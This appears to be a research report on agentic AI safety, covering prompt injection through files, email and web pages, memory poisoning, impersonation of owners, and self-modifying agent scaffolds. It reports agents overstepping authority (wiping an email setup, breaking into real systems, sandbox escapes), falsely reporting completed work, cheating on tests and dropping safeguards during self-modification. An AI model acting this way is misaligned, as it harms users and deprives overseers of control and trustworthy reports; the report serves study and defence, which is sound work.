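The internal studies need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Sun and colleagues avoided commercial models because of the cost and because separate filters might block a harmful request before the model could respond. The evidence on refusal thresholds and cold starts therefore comes entirely from open models, many of them small. It is unclear how far either finding applies to the leading commercial agents of late 2026.

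## Which dangers appear only once a model can act?

An agent can cause harm even when its user asks for nothing harmful. It may follow a stranger's instructions, go beyond what the user authorised, report work it hasn't done, or cheat on the task. Most of these failures have a milder form in chat, where the result is a bad answer that a person can ignore. Newer models do much better on several standard tests, but attacks designed for a particular agent still succeed.

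### How prompt injection works

In the earlier example, a complaint contains a hidden line that directs a refund to a different account. The owner asks the agent to deal with the day's complaints, and the agent calls the tool that opens them. The scaffold adds their full text to the prompt, including the attacker's line. When the model runs again, that line can make it likely to output a call for a refund to the attacker's account. If the shop's software allows the call, the scaffold makes the payment with the owner's permissions. The attacker can cause this without access to the payment system, by putting text where the agent will read it.

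The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as tokens in one sequence. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. Ordinary software, by contrast, can send commands to a database through one channel and a customer's text through another, so the text never runs as a command. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because a request to send a refund to a new account number doesn't look harmful.

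Chatbots face a weaker version of the problem. A chatbot that summarises a web page may repeat a false claim planted there, but a person reads the summary before anything happens. Users can also try to override the developer's instructions directly. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that this OpenAI model resisted 99.99% of such direct attempts and 97.13% of injections hidden in outside material. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so these figures allow only a rough comparison.

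The damage from prompt injection depends mostly on exposure, meaning whose text reaches the agent and what its tools can do. Whether a model obeys embedded instructions depends on its propensity to do so, but spotting a subtle attack also takes capability. Test scores mix these factors. *LivePI* (2026) defines success as *A* × *M*, where *A* is 1 if the injected text affected the agent's plan, tool calls or answer, and *M* is 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved. This avoids counting ordinary mistakes as attacks, but it also scores an agent as safe if it obeys the attacker and fails to achieve the goal. A more capable model could therefore score worse without being any more likely to obey injected instructions.

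### Attacks through files, email and web pages

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use its owner's files, email and command line. Its 120 scenarios are set in software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and computer operations. In each scenario, the user asks only for ordinary work over a 64-turn conversation. After about 45 turns, the agent encounters hostile content in a file of working procedures, an email from an apparently trusted sender, or a web page.

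The researchers ran each scenario three times per model and took the majority result. Some further runs in other scaffolds brought the total to 2,520 trials. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action.

| | Overall | Web page | Email | Procedure file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
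| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Every model was most vulnerable to attacks through procedure files, which an agent normally has good reason to follow. Attacks that aimed to leak data succeeded 65% of the time against Sonnet and 93% against GPT-5.1. But Sonnet never forwarded passwords or other credentials or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. Sonnet therefore seems to have firm limits on recognisably dangerous actions, but not on putting private data in a routine report.

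A comparison of three similar cases supports the same conclusion. Sonnet challenged the injected text when it gave a command, but when the text stated a false fact, Sonnet accepted it and repeated it in a report. Reporting problems was part of Sonnet's job, so filing the report did not look wrong.

The attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. On eight finance scenarios, the success rate against Sonnet rose from 50% in 10-turn conversations to 77.5% in 64-turn ones, and against GPT-5.1 from 75% to 95%. Sun and colleagues found that agents handled openly harmful requests more safely after a series of ordinary tasks, but both results can be right. Wei and colleagues suggest that as an agent learns about a workplace, it becomes more willing to follow instructions that seem to come from inside it. In a separate test, Sonnet leaked all 40 planted pieces of data when its files gave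 colleagues' names, but only 19 when they gave job titles. However, the full-length conversations also end with 16 requests for documents, so the success rate may have risen because the agent had more chances to leak something.

Wei and colleagues conclude that models which refuse harmful requests in chat comply with 40% to 75% of injected ones. These figures measure how vulnerable the agents are. They don't measure how much safety the models lost in the move from chat, because the main results include no chat condition and an injection hides the harm that a direct request would reveal.

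The study also reports that changing the scaffold raised the success rate against Sonnet from 40.0% to as much as 48.6%. The percentages for the two other scaffolds appear to be based on 72 scenarios rather than 120, so the difference could come from the choice of scenarios or from chance.

### How well newer models resist

Sonnet 4.6 had the best result in *ClawSafety*, but later Claude models are much harder to hijack. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes Anthropic's published results on a 19-scenario benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A single attack succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview. The success rate against Mythos Preview stayed near zero even when attackers had 100 attempts.

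In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, reports a further improvement.

Sonnet 4.6's two results, 14% on one benchmark and 40% on the other, show how much a success rate depends on the attacks in the test. A fixed set of attacks can also miss what a determined person would try. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that system, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Zero successes in 720 runs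 is good evidence about attacks like those in the test, but little evidence about new kinds of attack.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks, makes a similar point. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, describes it as the only known benchmark in which an attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded.

Even a low failure rate adds up when an agent reads a lot of hostile text. If GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% were its chance of resisting each attack, and the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks would be 1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attacks are not independent, because a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. This is why Mythos Preview's result after 100 attempts is encouraging.

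### Instructions that stay in memory

An injection normally ends with the session, but persistent memory can make it last. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. For example, a hostile complaint could lead the shop agent to save a note that a customer's refunds need no approval. In later prompts, the note looks like part of the agent's own records. The agent may no longer have the complaint to check it against, and deleting the complaint would not remove the note.

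*SafeClawBench* (2026) puts memory poisoning in a separate category, with 100 of its 600 test cases, because it does harm mainly by persisting. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) focuses on such attacks. Of its 330 cases, 300 pass through stored material and 30 act within one session. It scores an "inject" stage and a "trigger" stage. At both stages, attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on average against two personal assistants, OpenClaw and Nanobot, and 65% of the time against OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The benchmark dates from October 2026, so stored attacks remain a problem for recent agents.

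In the most detailed example, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server, persistent memory and a command line, and they could edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them.

One researcher persuaded another person's agent to help write a set of rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful ones. The agent followed them when reminded to check the document. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

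A chatbot with memory has a milder form of the same weakness, since a false note can distort its later answers. The danger is greater for an agent mainly because the note can affect payments and files long after anyone has stopped looking for an attack.

### Whose orders the agent follows

Some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* happened without any hidden text. The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the contents of nine. Another refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number when the researcher asked for the email itself.

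In another case, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in their first channel. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the false identity. It then deleted its stored memory and instructions and gave the researcher administrative access. The model could detect the impersonation, but its scaffold did not carry its suspicion into the new channel or require proof of identity.

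The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused to spread disguised instructions to other agents and rejected more than 14 variations on a message that falsely claimed administrator authority. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, so the eleven failures they describe can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

Chatbots also have to decide whose instructions count, but usually only between the developer's and the user's. An agent with email and a chat account may hear from dozens of people, including some who lie about who they are. The problem is partly one of capability, because the agent has to work out who is speaking and what that person may ask for, and partly one of exposure, because even a better model can't verify an identity if the scaffold gives it only a display name. *Agents of Chaos* tested only two models,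 so it can't show whether newer ones judge authority better.

### Doing more than the user asked

An over-eager agent exceeds its authority in order to finish a legitimate task. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told an agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher pressed it, the agent proposed resetting the whole account and asked the researcher, who had no right to approve the reset, for confirmation. It then wiped its own email setup, and the owner had to reinstall it.

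When another researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would run forever and said the setup was complete. But the same agents were often too timid, asking for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to work on their own. Faults in the scheduling software may explain some of this. An agent can ask too often about one kind of action and too seldom about another, so over-eagerness may not be a fixed trait of a model.

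Leading models also sometimes overstep their bounds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic found that these actions had minimal real-world impact.

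More serious cases arose in cybersecurity tests, where an agent is told to break into systems and oversteps by choosing the wrong target. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

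Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases. Claude was told during evaluation that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. The same actions would have harmed nobody in a closed simulation, so the harm came largely from the internet access, along with a capability that few earlier models had. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

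Users report many smaller incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of them from public posts. A language model labelled 43.4% as over-eagerness and 17.2% as destructive action, with some reports in both groups. It rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the number of uneventful sessions is unknown, so the reports show what users complain about but not how often agents overstep.

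The newest models may overstep less. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape from sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests, although it was better at finding security flaws. The improvement therefore seems to come from a lower propensity to escape rather than a loss of ability.

Some of the improvement could come from the model recognising the tests. Mythos 5.2 showed more signs of test awareness in Anthropic's behavioural audit than earlier Claude models did, and cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this affected the model's behaviour.

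A model that can only chat may also go beyond a request, for example by rewriting a whole text when the user wanted a spelling check. The user can discard the rewrite, but may not be able to recover an account that a model with tools has deleted.

### Reporting work that was not done

The agent in *Agents of Chaos* wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server, where the owner could see it. The agent had probably confused its local setup with the account itself, so the false report may reflect poor understanding more than dishonesty.

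Chatbots also produce false statements, including about their own work, such as "I checked the calculation" when the answer was a guess. A reader can often check a chatbot's answer directly, but may have only an agent's own report of what it did over hundreds of steps.

Newer models seem much more honest about their work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's system card, reports that in a test of coding work, 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's. The two models were released within months of each other.

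AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looked at models that had broken the rules of a test. When AISI asked the models about it, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said their actions were permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

### Cheating on tasks

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Cheating includes objective hacking, often called reward hacking, where a model raises the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. A chatbot can write code that works only on the examples in the question, but it can't alter the software that grades it.

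AISI gave agents hacking challenges in which they had to find a hidden piece of text within set limits. Every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems other than the target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. A language model checked the runs and may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

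One challenge was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The agent kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into AISI's own systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to learn how a test was scored.

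Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary work. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. This behavior is as much over-eager action as cheating, so the score covers both.

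The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

| | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
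| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

### How much of the spread comes from the model

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, and differences in the tasks can't explain it because every model faced the same scenarios. Differences between the models probably account for most of it. Capability is a less likely cause, since AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Knowing the developer doesn't reliably predict a model's rate either, because Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

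Capability could still affect whether an agent cheats in individual cases. An agent that can't solve a task honestly has more reason to look for a shortcut, as AISI's impossible challenge suggests. To separate propensity to cheat from capability, researchers would need to compare models on tasks that all of them can complete without cheating.

With only one rate per model, we also can't tell how much of the rate comes from the model itself and how much from its interaction with the scaffold. That interaction could change how the models rank here, as it does in tests of ability.

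A model that rarely misbehaves in one setting may do so often in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The weights were the same in both conditions, and only the input text differed.

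## How do agents modify themselves, and what do they gain?

In most of the tests described so far, people wrote the scaffold and it didn't change during the test. But a scaffold is a set of files, so an agent that can edit files can also edit its own scaffold. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that rewrite their own tools, instructions and control loops. The best of them score far higher than the agents they started from, though some of the gains disappear on other tests.

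### What can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-modification into changes to the scaffold and changes to the model. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, while model changes are slower but more stable. Changes to different parts of the scaffold also vary in how long they last and how easily a person can find and undo them.

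| What changes | How long it lasts | Inspecting it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | Easy to read, but notes pile up | Delete the note |
| Tools | As long as the tool's file stays in place | People can read and test the code | Restore the old file |
| Workflow, such as the order of steps | Until the next edit, across all tasks | Easy to read, but the effects appear only over whole runs | Restore the old version |
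| Scaffold code | Until the next edit, which it may also influence | Readable, but large rewrites are hard to follow | Restore a copy kept out of the agent's reach |
| Model weights | Until further training, in every scaffold that uses them | Nobody can read the change directly | Reload the old weights, losing all later training |

Restoring a file is easy only if someone knows which one caused the problem. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites an earlier result that attempts to trace failures from unstructured logs found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

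Researchers call self-improvement recursive when one improvement helps to produce the next. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change the agent keeps alters how it makes later improvements. The shop agent's faster refund script would fail this test because it only speeds up refunds. A better file editor could pass, since a coding agent uses its editor both for ordinary work and for changing itself.

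### Proof or trial

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with a routine for its ordinary work, a routine that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the program itself, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. A typical utility function is

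*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

which is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step *t* until the end of its life at *T*. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with possible proofs. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that doing so immediately gives higher utility than leaving the program alone.

This standard is demanding because the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. Any part of the program can change, and Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007) notes that the best rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

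The machine has to reject improvements that it cannot prove are beneficial. Some are unprovable in principle, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. For agents built on language models, the practical obstacle is much larger, because nobody has axioms from which to prove how a model with billions of weights will respond to a new search tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

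The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore replaces the proof with a trial. It builds the modified agent and scores it on coding problems. A trial is feasible but much weaker than a proof. The score is noisy, it covers only the tasks in the test, and an agent can raise it by objective hacking, as one DGM agent did in a separate experiment.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

The DGM starts with one simple agent that has a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. It scores this agent on a benchmark and adds it to an archive. Then it repeats six steps, described here with the settings for SWE-bench.

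1. *Choose a parent.* Each agent in the archive gets a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*), where α is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
2. *Diagnose its failures.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed, along with the benchmark's hidden tests and their results.
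3. *Propose a change.* The same model picks one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request for a programmer.
4. *Edit the code.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, as it would any other programming task. The result is a child agent.
5. *Score the child.* The child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these and ranks among the top two in the archive, it goes on to a set of 200.
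6. *Keep the child.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The first step favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The weaker agent is therefore slightly more likely to become the next parent.

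Although this process is called "self-improvement", the agent controls only part of it. Another model diagnoses the agent's faults, and the agent cannot change the rules for choosing which agents to modify or which new versions to keep. The diagnosing model could have passed on answers from the hidden tests, but Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

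### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The underlying model's weights never changed, so every gain came from the scaffold. The DGM gave its agents an editor that could display selected lines and replace specific text. It also had them make several attempts at a task and use another model call to pick the best. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run, so the starting and final scores were not obtained on equal budgets.

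The Polyglot results also show that scores from a search can overstate how much an agent improved. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, about 7 points more than on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored 14% on both. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select an agent whose score was partly due to luck. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be too high for the same reason.

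Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These scores come from the tasks used in the search:

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, each edit builds on the one before, so a single bad change holds back everything that follows. The fourth row shows the effect of removing recursion, with the starting agent doing all the editing. That version achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone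 probably doesn't explain the difference.

To find out whether the improved scaffolds would help other models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model and left the scaffold as it was.

| Scaffold evolved on | New model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
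| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but gains of about one point on Polyglot hardly do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40-point gain may also be due as much to weaknesses in the starting scaffold as to strengths in the evolved one. It did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold, which suggests that something in that scaffold was limiting its performance.

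Each scaffold also helped on the benchmark it was not evolved on. The one evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly as much as the one evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

### Other ways to search

The idea of an improver that improves itself predates the DGM. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and applies it to its own code. Each new improver is

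*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

which means that the previous improver receives its own code, the language model *L* and a measure *û* of how well an improver does on other tasks, and returns a new version of itself.

Gödel Agent changes its own code while running. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it reads its current algorithm, measures its performance, patches the code in place and calls itself again. SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) edits its whole codebase between runs, as the DGM does. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

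These coding agents raise the question of which version to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system, the HGM, pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

promise = tasks solved by the whole family / tasks attempted by the whole family

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 9 of 30, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 18 of 30. A has the better score of the two agents, but B and its descendants have together solved 55% of their tasks, compared with 37.5% for A and its descendants, so the HGM would usually build on B. This combined success rate had a correlation of 0.78 with long-run improvement on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures used by the DGM and SICA.

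The better measure mostly saved computation. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM solved 34 (56.7%), the DGM 32 (53.3%) and SICA 30 (50.0%). Differences of two tasks could easily be due to chance, but the HGM used less than half as much computing time as the DGM.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works without the search. It takes mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, and adds instructions that prompt the model to write its own tools as it works on a problem. In one case, the model wrote a program to display library catalogue files that it could not otherwise read. This is not self-modification in the lasting sense used here, because the scaffold stays the same and the model writes the tools for the problem at hand.

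Four models scored 3 to 5 points higher on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified when they wrote tools. On the 60-task subset, Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0%, well above the published scores of the HGM and the DGM. But it started from a different scaffold, so its lead may come as much from a good starting point as from the new tools.

### The strongest systems of 2026

Two systems could reasonably be called the strongest of 2026, one for its benchmark scores and the other for how its developers tested it.

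The first is the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), which builds on the HGM. Earlier systems propose each change after looking at a single failed run. The MGM adds two methods (Liu, Liu and colleagues, *Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026). In one, the agent compares its own runs on different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring fault from an accident. In the other, the agent compares its run with that of an agent from another family on the same task, and can adopt what worked.

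With the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the MGM raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to about 93%. The HGM reached 77.9% with the same model and the same number of tests and edits. On SWE-bench Verified, the MGM raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the HGM raised it to 73.3%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few repeats and tested mostly on sets of 60 tasks.

The second system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, gave every version of the agent the same dollar budget and graded it on data it never saw. In eight days, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years scored 0.749.

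The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the search did not include. The agent keeps several approaches going instead of always refining the current best, and it reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. The summaries made prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

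AIDE² is the more convincing of the two because it used equal budgets and hidden grading, though its tasks don't allow a direct comparison with the MGM. But its main run was less recursive than its title suggests, because the engineers' agent made every edit, as the starting agent did in the weaker version of the DGM. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent would be a better editor. After three runs each, agents edited by the improved agent reached an average grade of 0.780, and those edited by the engineers' agent reached 0.782. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

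The improved agent is also hard to understand, although anyone can read its code. Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which of its parts are responsible for the gains. One rule was meant to avoid choosing lucky solutions, but when they replayed it on past runs, they found that it had never changed a choice.

### Whether the gains last and transfer

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence on both questions. In its system, ELITE, an agent makes seven separate changes to the same parent agent, reads the resulting code and combines the changes that fit together. It doesn't use proofs or benchmark scores to choose changes. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs properly. Without those checks, the average score over three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

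In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. The first of five accepted changes produced 21.7 of the 26.7 points. The gains seem to level off, perhaps because the first changes fix the most obvious faults. AIDE², by contrast, still found improvements at step 85 of its 100-step run. Scores can't rise above 100%, so a flat curve near the top may mean the test has become too easy to show further progress.

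Agents built on recent models and established scaffolds can still be improved. Starting from mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%. It also raised scores by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot.

Ren and colleagues then compared ELITE with new runs of the DGM and HGM. All three started from the same scaffold and modified it in the SWE-bench Pro setting, but only the DGM and HGM used scores from that benchmark to guide the search. The table gives the change in percentage points.

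| Model and system | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DGM | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HGM | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, DGM | +16.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, HGM | +15.0 | +6.0 | +8.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE | +12.3 | +8.7 | +11.3 |

With DeepSeek, the DGM and HGM improved on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that guided them, but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks. Fitting to SWE-bench Pro can't explain most of the improvement, because ELITE gained nearly as much there without seeing a score during its search. The starting scaffold may have suited SWE-bench Pro badly, leaving more to fix.

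A variant of ELITE gives clearer evidence of fitting to a benchmark. It tested each of the seven changes on SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one, instead of combining them. It scored 91.7% on that benchmark, compared with 85.6% for ordinary ELITE, but only 62.0% on Polyglot, where ordinary ELITE scored 69.3% and the starting agent 64.0%. Choosing by score seems to have improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on the other, although Ren and colleagues ran this variant only once.

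Whether gains transfer to other benchmarks also depends on the search method. When Liu and colleagues moved scaffolds evolved on Polyglot to SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold evolved by the MGM raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the one evolved by the HGM lowered it to 13.3%. A gain on the benchmark used in the search is therefore weak evidence of a better agent until someone tests the agent on another benchmark.

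Self-modification has also become much cheaper. The new DGM run with DeepSeek cost about $45 and the ELITE run about $8, compared with $22,000 for the original DGM. The models and test settings differ, but this kind of experiment no longer requires a well-funded laboratory.

### Training a successor

All these coding and research agents left their models' weights unchanged, but an agent can change those too. The survey from Ren, Chen and colleagues covers methods in which a model may write its own training examples, judge its own answers, or learn from the results of tasks it tries. The change then stays with the model when it is used in other scaffolds, including ones the agent never modified.

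AI that helps engineers train the next model is a separate case, although people also call it recursive self-improvement. The agent that writes the training code may not change, while the new model can differ from it in both capability and propensity. AIDE² comes close to this because its tasks include training models, but its search did not change Gemini 3 Flash, the model that ran its research agents.

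The results from scaffold editing therefore can't tell us how quickly models could improve by helping to train their successors.

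## Does safe behaviour survive self-modification?

A self-improving agent keeps the changes that raise its score, so a safeguard that the score doesn't measure can disappear unnoticed. Suppose the shop's refund agent can edit its own scaffold, and the owner scores it on how many complaints it settles in an hour. An edit that merges two steps might also drop the check that holds large refunds for the owner's approval. The score doesn't penalise the missing check, so the edit stays. Dropping the check may even raise the score, because the agent no longer waits for approval, and selection then favours the unsafe version.

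### How small risks add up

Suppose each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of removing an untested safeguard. The probability that the safeguard survives *n* changes is 0.99ⁿ, or about 45% after 80 changes. An agent with ten such safeguards would have only about a 0.03% chance of still having all of them after the same 80 changes.

The safeguard's chance of surviving depends on how many accepted changes separate the original agent from the one in use. The DGM ran for 80 rounds, but its agents formed a branching tree, so its best agent was the product of fewer than 80 changes. AIDE² accepted seven changes, which would give the safeguard a 93% chance of surviving.

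Now suppose the owner tests every candidate for the safeguard and rejects any that lack it. With a perfect test, the safeguard never disappears. If the test misses 5% of removals, the risk per change falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the safeguard's chance of surviving 80 changes rises to about 96%. Repeating the test in later rounds helps further if its misses are random, but not if it never covers the situation in which the safeguard matters.

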